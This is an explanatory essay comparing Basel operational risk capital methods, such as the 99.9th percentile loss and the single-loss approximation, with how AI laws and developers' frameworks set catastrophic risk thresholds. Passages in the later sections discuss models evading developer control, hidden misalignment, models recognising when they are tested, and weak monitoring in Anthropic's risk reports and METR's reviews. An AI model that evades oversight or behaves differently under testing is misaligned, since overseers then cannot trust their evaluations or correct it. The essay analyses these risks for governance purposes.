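# Can catastrophic AI risk thresholds be quantified like operational risk capital?

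## What do operational risk capital and an AI risk tolerance measure?

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. Every bank also carries credit risk (borrowers fail to repay) and market risk (prices move the wrong way), and regulators require banks to hold capital against all three. From the mid-2000s, large banks could use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed for operational risk. The models had to estimate a loss so large that a bank should exceed it in only one year out of a thousand.

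Developers of advanced AI systems face a similar problem. Some failures would be rare and very severe, there is little past experience, and somebody has to decide how likely such a failure has to be before a developer adds safeguards or holds a system back. The banks' experience is useful here only if operational risk capital and an AI risk tolerance measure comparable things. They mostly do, although a bank fixes a probability and works out the loss, while an AI risk tolerance fixes a level of harm and limits its probability.

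### Operational risk and bank capital

The official definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international standards for bank capital. The definition, given in the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (2023), includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors work out how much capital a bank needs. National authorities write the Committee's standards into their own rules, such as the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Revised Framework for Regulatory Capital Assessment* (2019).

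A rogue trader who hides unauthorised positions until they collapse causes an operational loss. IFLR's *PRIMER*, a trade-press guide, gives the example of an error in an accounting system. Legal settlements and penalties can also be operational losses. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2014) cites a $25 billion settlement between American states and five large mortgage servicers, and $5.8 billion in penalties up to that point for the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

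A bank can remove market risk by closing a position and credit risk by selling a loan. Ames and colleagues point out that a bank can't remove operational risk this way, because it comes with every activity and product, and that the exposure has no clear upper limit. These features are the best reason to compare AI risk with operational risk rather than with market or credit risk.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, so that the bank can still pay what it owes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the clearest account of how the amount is set, though it covers credit risk under Basel II, the Committee's 2004 framework. Banks expect some losses every year and cover them through their prices and through provisions, which are sums set aside in advance. Capital covers losses above that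 expected level. In the worst imaginable year a bank would lose everything it had lent, but holding enough capital for such an unlikely event would be wasteful. Supervisors therefore decide how often they are willing to see a bank become insolvent, and set the amount of capital accordingly.

Basel II required a bank that used the internal model approach to operational risk to meet a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year. This percentile is the annual loss that a bank should exceed with a probability of one in a thousand. The Basel Committee has since replaced the approach, officially called the Advanced Measurement Approach, with a single formula.

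"Once in a thousand years" refers to the chance that a bank's operational losses will exceed the capital held against them in a single year. If a thousand similar banks had independent losses, about one would exceed its capital each year. The phrase is confusing because no bank has a thousand years of records or will stay the same for that long.

The 99.9% figure is not a measured failure rate. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision said it set the credit-risk figure so high because some of the funds that count as capital absorb losses less well than the rest, and because banks' own estimates would inevitably contain errors. Part of the number is therefore a safety margin against bad modelling, and that margin may be the wrong size for another field that adopts the number.

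### Frontier AI, catastrophe and tolerance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. California's legislature needed a definition that was easier to check, so Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which it passed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

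SB 53 also gives "catastrophic risk" a size. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

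- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The money limit is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The mortgage settlement cost its five banks a combined twenty-five times as much. The definition gives figures for the harm but none for its probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so a developer could not tell whether a one-in-a-million chance counts.

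A risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer or public authority will accept. It becomes a risk threshold when someone writes it down as a probability and a severity of harm, beyond which the developer must act. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the approach that developers' safety frameworks most often adopt, using ability as a proxy for risk. They are popular because testers can measure ability far more easily than risk. But as Koessler and colleagues note, the risk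 also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. The same test score can therefore correspond to very different chances of disaster.

### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows the probability that the total loss in a year, L, will be greater than a given amount x, written G(x) = P(L > x). The curve starts high, because small losses are common, and falls as x grows. Safety engineers use a similar curve, the F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people against N.

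The figures below are invented. They describe the losses that might follow from the activities of one imaginary firm.

| Loss in one year greater than | Annual probability | On average, once in |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 2 years |
| $100 million | 20% | 5 years |
| $1 billion | 1% | 100 years |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 10,000 years |

Suppose the firm is a bank whose supervisor has fixed the probability at 0.1%. The modeller finds that row and reads off the loss, which is $5 billion. The bank must be able to absorb that amount from capital and from whatever it has already set aside for expected losses.

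Now suppose the firm develops AI. The modeller fixes the harm, say at SB 53's $1 billion, and reads rightwards to the probability, which is 1% a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tolerance. If the tolerance is one in 10,000 a year, the risk is a hundred times too high. If it is one in 50, the developer may go ahead.

The bank solves G(x) = 0.001 for x. The AI developer calculates G(h) for a chosen harm h and checks whether it is at or below a chosen probability p. The two methods are equivalent, because G(h) is at or below p exactly when the loss at probability p is no larger than h. In the table, the loss at one in 10,000 is $20 billion, which is more than $1 billion, so the developer fails by either method. Both methods rely on the far end of the curve, so an estimate of it that is good enough for one is good enough for the other.

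The direction of reading does change the effect of an error. If a second modeller thinks each of the three largest losses in the table is ten times as likely, the bank's figure rises from $5 billion to $20 billion, and the developer's probability rises from 1% to 10%. With a tolerance of 5%, the developer would release the system on the first modeller's curve and hold it back on the second's, whereas the bank could hold an amount of capital between the two figures.

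Both methods also fail to measure how severe outcomes are beyond the point they pick out. Two banks can have the same 99.9th percentile loss of $5 billion even if the next-worse loss is $6 billion at one and $600 billion at the other. Similarly, an incident with 51 deaths and one with five million both exceed SB 53's threshold. One remedy is to set limits at several points along the curve. Koessler and colleagues found this approach to be much more common among regulators than a single pair of numbers, at least for deaths.

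Another option is to use expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, Britain's Health and Safety Executive told inspectors of chemical sites to guide their judgement by the expected number of deaths, because research had cast doubt on formulas that give large accidents extra weight. The drawback is that one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm, though many people would not regard them as the same risk.

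### Where the two curves differ

A bank's figure covers its total losses in a year, whereas SB 53 applies to each incident separately. The difference matters little for very rare events, because two are extremely unlikely to happen in the same year unless they have a common cause.

The period over which risk is measured matters more. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry measures risk per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it fits the business cycle, but add that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A one-year limit would miss an attack that took longer to prepare, even if a model had made it possible.

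The two measures also differ in their baseline. A bank's operational losses are its own, but cyberattacks happened before frontier AI and would continue without it. A developer therefore needs two curves, one for the world with the new model and one for the world without it, and must judge the risk by the gap between them. Koessler and colleagues want that gap measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

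There is no agreed definition of the world "without" the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers compare new models with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. If the test allows each release to be a little riskier than the last, total risk can rise substantially without any release failing, a problem that bank capital does not have.

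### Estimating, choosing and acting

To ask whether AI risk thresholds can be "quantified" is to run together three jobs that can go wrong separately.

Estimating means drawing the curve, which risk managers call risk analysis. This is a factual matter, however uncertain, because an incident of a given size has some probability of happening next year, and an estimate of that probability can be more or less accurate.

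Choosing how much risk is acceptable is not factual in that way, so a better curve will not settle it. Even experienced regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the British authority treated an annual probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. The Swiss environment office set the corresponding limits for fixed installations and tunnels at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. Both Swiss limits are lower by a factor of 100,000, and it would be odd to attribute that difference to a miscalculation by either country.

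A chosen limit also means little without its scope. The US regulator of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone who saw only the change from 30 to 100 would think the rule had become three times as lax.

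Acting means comparing the estimate with the limit and responding to the result. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in industrial safety, which divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In the middle region, a firm may carry on if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took this to mean that the firm must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

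Under the internal model approach, supervisors set the confidence level at 99.9%, the bank estimated its operational losses at that level, and the required action was always to hold enough capital to cover them. That capital lets a bank survive a rogue trader's losses but does not prevent them. An AI developer over its threshold has to make the harm less likely or less severe, or not proceed, so the AI number has to support a harder decision than the bank's did.

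Koessler and colleagues doubt that today's risk estimates are reliable enough to determine decisions. They would let risk thresholds inform decisions instead, mainly by helping developers decide where to set capability thresholds. A company that crossed a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, before going further. They also warn that once a release depends on an estimate, the company has a reason to want a low one, and with so much uncertainty a low one is not hard to produce. One partial defence is to split the estimate up, so that different assessors judge different steps towards a biological attack, such as acquiring, formulating and releasing the agent, and none controls the final figure.

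## Do AI developers and laws set numerical limits today?

At the end of 2026, some AI developers and some laws use numbers to define how much harm counts as catastrophic. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published a maximum probability of catastrophe, and California, New York and the European Union have not set one for them. The companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and their own staff judge whether a model has crossed one.

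### What the companies have written down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and chose not to adopt a legal definition. It lists four abilities that call for stronger safeguards:

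- helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- committing sabotage, from a position of trust, that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe;
- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large research teams, especially in AI itself.

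For new weapons, Anthropic indicates a scale of harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19, but gives no probability. It recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm, but doesn't say how large an increase counts as significant.

The most precise numbers in the policy concern the speed of research. A model crosses the fourth threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. AI progress at twice its normal rate would also count, if automation plausibly explained much of the doubling. Because progress compounds, if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

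Even this number has been hard to define. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take its February wording to mean a doubling of either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and that it meant AI progress. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

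Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold safety buffer between the models the company tested and the next capability threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

Crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in some situations,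 for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

Under the established risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or estimates any risks. Anthropic, however, says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. That fairly describes the science, but it means the company judges its own arguments without a fixed standard.

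*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their cyberattack thresholds differently. A model crosses the "High" threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It crosses the higher "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model crosses Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because a capable model adds little harm if few attackers can use it.

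Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In 2025 it said the right threshold was "not clear at present", and in February 2026 it removed the cyber category.

| Developer | Figure for harm | Figure for probability | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None in general; a comparison with COVID-19 for new weapons | None | A capability threshold, followed by the judgement of two executives |
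| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None | A High or Critical capability |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Severe scale", with no figure | None | Enough help to attackers to add severe expected harm |

OpenAI's figures come from its general definition of severe harm. They show what kind of disaster the company is worried about, but not how likely that disaster would have to be before OpenAI held a model back.

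xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published a numerical acceptance criterion, but for something other than catastrophe. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests put to it in testing. This is a useful measure of how well a model refuses, and anyone with the same test can check it. It is still a long way from a probability of harm. If people sent a million such requests in a year, a model at the limit would answer 50,000 of them, and the damage would depend on who was asking and what they did with the answers.

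An earlier draft of xAI's framework also contained specific capability thresholds. The final version left them out, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A month before the final version, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, then combined the ratings, weighted by importance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

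The evaluators want a risk tolerance to state both a probability and a severity, but their scoring does not require both from the start. One criterion requires only a clear tolerance for each type of risk, which could be a scenario described without numbers. A company might state its limit for cyber risk in economic damage and its limit for biological risk in deaths. Even so, every developer scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

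Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances, was the weakest of the four categories. OpenAI scored highest in it with 28%, followed by Meta with 27%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 75% in risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. Developers could therefore improve their governance considerably by copying each other, but none has a good numerical tolerance for the others to copy.

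These scores measure documents, so a company could do well with a detailed framework that it ignores, or badly because it publishes little about its careful private procedures. The criteria also test whether a threshold exists, but not whether it is set at the right level. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati developer that came third. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 policy that the company has since rewritten. None of this makes the tolerances any better, though, since the July 2026 policy contains no probability limit either.

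### Marginal risk

Some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a world without it, but they use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares its cyber threshold with a world "without generative AI". Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's measure of marginal risk takes account of what other developers are doing now.

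Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1.1% after the release of a new model, and the developer will accept a rise of at most half a percentage point. These figures are invented.

| Baseline | Annual chance in that world | Rise to 1.1% | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 0.1% | 1.0 point | No |
| Best models of 2023 | 0.3% | 0.8 points | No |
| Rivals' current models | 1.0% | 0.1 points | Yes |

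The model, the final risk and the limit are the same in every row. Two companies could therefore publish the same limit of half a point and reach opposite decisions about the same system because they measured from different baselines. A numerical limit is incomplete without a stated baseline.

The argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that one developer cannot control the total risk. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. This is a reasonable argument about what one company should do, but every company can make the same argument at once, so it is a poor guide to how much danger the public is in. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across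 the industry.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. Its regular risk reports must give the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even when the company believes its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. The company must also describe its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules cover approval and disclosure but set no upper limit on absolute risk.

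### What the laws require

New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures for harm as California's SB 53, according to Anterola and colleagues. In both laws, the figures determine which disasters a developer has to consider, but not how much risk of such a disaster is acceptable.

SB 53 leaves the developer to fill that gap. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to avoid numerical limits, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to keep a risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep it below one in 10,000.

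When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks there too, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but they have nothing to compare the remaining risk with unless someone has written down a measurable limit.

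The European Union comes closest to requiring an estimate. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for both risk modelling (tracing how a model could lead to harm) and risk estimation. Signatories must use "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define these, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are. Two companies could therefore follow the code in good faith and produce estimates that can't be compared.

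This arrangement follows the voluntary commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. AI developers both choose the limit and estimate the risk, whereas under Basel II the regulator chose the limit and the bank made the estimate.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the best example of a developer judging catastrophic risk without a numerical limit. When Anthropic introduced these reports in February, it said they would "quantify risk" across all its deployed models, but the August report gives its main conclusions in words. For example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, was low.

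Anthropic built this conclusion from smaller claims. One was that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and still unknown to the company, was "very unlikely". Anthropic based this on experience with its earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, the details of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each ground alone made hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger claim is legitimate if they could fail independently. But several might fail together if a model can recognise when it is being tested, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

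*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, identifies two ratings that had worsened since the February report. Misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". The other rating was for known types of chemical and biological weapon, where Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. A bank would recognise this as a failed internal process, the core of operational risk. The earlier weapons rating had therefore relied partly on a flawed safeguard.

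Anthropic's policy gives no way to tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" mattered. The policy's goal is to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but it doesn't define that phrase with a number, so no particular rise in the risk estimate would require a different decision.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an outside review of Anthropic's misalignment findings in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training models to behave well.

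A model's limited ability protects people only until a more capable model replaces it, whereas good safeguards might carry over to the new model. Anthropic anticipates this problem in its policy. It allows the argument for safety to rely heavily on limited ability at first, but expects evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour to take over as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

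The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these for anyone who wants a numerical threshold. Suppose a hypothetical method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% confident that the risk is low should be only about 86% confident after a "low" result. In general, a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Setting a stricter limit would not help, because the weakness is in the measurement.

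Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

For a second review, in November, METR had much wider access, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk of AI accelerating research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's (2026) earlier review of the equivalent part of the February report found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

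## How did banks calculate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss?

A bank that used the internal model approach had to state its one-in-a-thousand-year loss as an amount of money, whereas Anthropic could report its misalignment risk as "low". Most of these banks estimated how often losses happen and how large they are, then simulated a very large number of years.

Banks ran elaborate simulations, but a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator often gives nearly the same answer. The formula also shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the chance of a single enormous loss.

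### Who needed a model, and what went into it

Basel II let banks choose how to calculate operational risk capital. They could hold capital equal to a fixed percentage of their income, which was 15% under the simplest option, or build their own model and ask their supervisor to approve it. In the US, banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure had to use the internal model approach, and other banks could opt in, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's summary, *Key Aspects of the Final Rule on Risk-Based Capital Standards*.

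The Basel Committee did not prescribe a statistical method. It did require every model to use four inputs, which the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) sets out:

- internal losses, meaning the bank's own records over at least five years (three when it first adopted the approach);
- external losses, meaning what other banks had lost, taken from public reports or pooled industry data;
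- scenario analysis, in which managers and risk experts judge how severe plausible losses could be;
- business environment and internal control factors, which are signs that risk is rising or falling, such as growing business volume or better checks on staff.

Each bank decided how much weight to give each input, as long as it could justify the choice. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) surveyed 42 banks that had approval to use the approach or were serious candidates for it. Scenarios made the largest direct contribution to capital, with a median of 55%, compared with 37% for external losses, 31% for the bank's own losses and 11% for business and control factors. These are medians, so they need not add up to 100%.

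### The loss distribution approach

Banks usually used a method from insurance called the loss distribution approach. Actuaries have been working out the total of a random number of claims, each of random size, since the early twentieth century.

Banks first sorted their losses by business line and type of event. The Basel Committee's standard grid has 56 combinations, from eight business lines, such as retail banking and asset management, and seven event types: internal fraud, external fraud, employment and workplace safety, improper treatment of clients or faulty products, damage to physical assets, system failures, and errors in carrying out transactions.

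Sorting matters because the frequency and size of losses differ so much between combinations. Rachev, Chernobai and Menn, in *Empirical Examination of Operational Loss Distributions*, describe figures that 89 banks supplied for 2001. External fraud in retail banking accounted for 38% of all losses by number, while damage to physical assets in commercial banking accounted for 0.1%. Yet each made up more than 10% of the money lost, so a single curve fitted to both would not describe either well.

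But the more categories a bank used, the fewer losses it had in each. Nearly half of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's survey used 20 categories or fewer, including one that used only one, while four used more than a thousand. Banks also had to use judgement to sort their losses. Ames and colleagues, for example, ask whether the rigging of LIBOR was internal fraud or a bad business practice. The same large loss might raise the capital figure sharply in one category and hardly change it in another.

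For each category, the bank then fitted a frequency distribution and a severity distribution. For frequency, 39 of the 42 banks used the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If a bank averages N losses a year, the probability of exactly k losses is

P(K = k) = e^(−N) × N^k / k!

With an average of ten losses a year, the chance of exactly ten is about 12.5%, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. Some banks used the negative binomial distribution, which lets the number of losses vary more from year to year.

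Banks agreed much less about severity. Fourteen of the 42 fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, to all the losses in a category. Thirteen used a generalised Pareto distribution for the largest losses only. The simplest Pareto distribution, for losses above a threshold u, is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−1/ξ)

where X is the size of one loss and ξ is the tail parameter. If ξ is 0.7, a loss ten times as large is about 27 times as rare. That is a slow decline. Under a bell curve, the probability of extreme values falls away far faster.

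The loss for the whole year is the sum of a random number of random losses:

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_K

To simulate one year, a computer draws the number of losses, K, from the frequency distribution, draws that many losses from the severity distribution, and adds them up. After a million simulated years, the thousandth-largest annual total is the estimate of the 99.9th percentile. Bankers call such a percentile value-at-risk, or VaR.

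Simulating more years of losses reduces the random error in the simulation, but it adds no evidence about real losses and can't correct a badly chosen severity distribution. Ames and colleagues noted in 2014 that many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of real data.

The last step was to combine the categories. By default, a bank had to calculate the 99.9th percentile for each category and add the results. This method assumes every category has its one-in-a-thousand-year loss in the same year, which usually overstates the total. A supervisor could let a bank use its own estimates of how losses in different categories move together, which usually lowered its capital requirement.

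The most common tool for this was a copula, a mathematical function that joins separate distributions and determines how often their bad years coincide. Fifteen of the 42 banks used the Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve. US regulators called this choice inappropriate in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014), because the Gaussian copula makes the most extreme losses in different categories effectively independent. It therefore underestimates the chance that these losses occur together, which would do a bank the most damage.

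Even adding the separate percentiles of two loss categories can understate their combined percentile. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, showed that this can happen if losses are skewed and heavy-tailed enough. It typically happens when the tail parameter is above 1, where the average loss is infinite.

### The single-loss approximation

In *Operational VaR*, Böcker and Klüppelberg criticized simulation for producing "black box" results, since a bank can see how each assumption affects the answer only by running the model repeatedly. They showed that a simple formula comes close to the simulated figure when loss severities are heavy-tailed.

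Take a very large amount x. With heavy-tailed losses, the year's total exceeds x almost only when one loss exceeds x by itself. If a bank averages N losses a year, and each has a small probability P(X > x) of being that large, then the probability that at least one of them is that large is about N times P(X > x). So

P(L > x) ≈ N × P(X > x)

The bank is looking for the x that makes the left-hand side equal to 0.001. Dividing by N gives

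P(X > x) ≈ 0.001 / N

The 99.9th percentile of the annual total is therefore close to the (1 − 0.001/N) quantile of a single loss (a quantile is a percentile written as a fraction). This result, called the single-loss approximation, holds for both of the usual frequency distributions and for a large family of heavy-tailed severity distributions, including the lognormal and the Pareto. It becomes more accurate as the percentile approaches 100%.

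A simulation in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007) provides a check on the approximation. It used data from a Basel Committee survey to model a bank with $100 billion of assets and 500 losses a year above $10,000. With a Pareto distribution and a tail parameter of 1, the simulation gave a capital figure of $5 billion. The approximation gives $10,000 × (500/0.001), which is also $5 billion.

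The formula uses the average number of losses per year but not how much that number varies from year to year, so at very high percentiles the choice between the Poisson and the negative binomial distribution hardly matters. The shape of the severity distribution for small and medium-sized losses hardly matters either, and Böcker and Klüppelberg therefore regard modelling the whole distribution as "superfluous" for anyone who wants only the percentile. A bank could record thousands of card frauds and mistyped payments and still learn very little about the figure its supervisor wanted.

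### An example bank

Suppose a bank has only one category of loss, with an average of ten losses a year above €1 million. The sizes of these losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail parameter of 0.7. These figures are invented, but the tail parameter is within the range researchers have estimated from real bank losses.

With N equal to 10, 0.001/N is 0.0001. The bank therefore needs the 0.9999 quantile of a single loss, the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. Setting (x/€1 million)^(−1/0.7) equal to 0.0001 and solving for x gives

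x = €1 million × 10,000^0.7 ≈ €631 million

Half of this bank's losses are below about €1.6 million. The average loss is about €3.3 million, so an average year costs about €33 million. The one-in-a-thousand year costs 19 times as much, and the bank has almost certainly never recorded a loss large enough to cause one.

A single event dominates because one huge loss is much more likely than two large ones in the same year. The chance that at least one loss in the year exceeds €631 million is about one in 1,000. Two losses of more than half that size would also reach that total, but the chance of this is only about one in 280,000. Credit risk is different because a recession can make thousands of borrowers default together, so the total loss can be large even if no single loan is. Ames and colleagues conclude that operational risk capital is in effect sized to cover "the single worst case".

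The same formula gives the probability of exceeding a chosen level of harm, which is the figure an AI developer would want. The example bank's annual probability of losing more than €1 billion is 10 × 1,000^(−1/0.7), or about one in 1,900.

A bank's final capital requirement could be lower than the modelled figure. The bank could leave out expected losses, about €33 million here, if it could show that it already accounted for them elsewhere. It could also deduct up to 20% of the operational risk requirement for insurance, which on €631 million would be about €126 million.

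But Ames and colleagues knew of no US bank that had obtained any relief for its insurance by 2014, and the European banks that had obtained some got far less than 20%. Regulators worried that insurers might dispute a large claim or pay it late, even though a bank in trouble would need the money at once. Banks also struggled to measure the benefit, because insurance policies don't divide risks into the Basel Committee's event types.

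### When the approximation fails

The approximation leaves out the ordinary losses that occur in the same year as the enormous one. For the example bank these average about €33 million, so the formula gives a figure about 5% too low. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the tail parameter.

The approximation's error grows with the number of losses. For a credit card issuer with 10,000 losses a year above €10,000 and the same tail parameter of 0.7, the approximation gives €794 million. But the issuer's ordinary losses add up to an average of €333 million a year, so the formula misses a large part of the total. It also works badly for thin-tailed losses, where a terrible year usually results from many moderate losses, and for percentiles much lower than the 99.9th.

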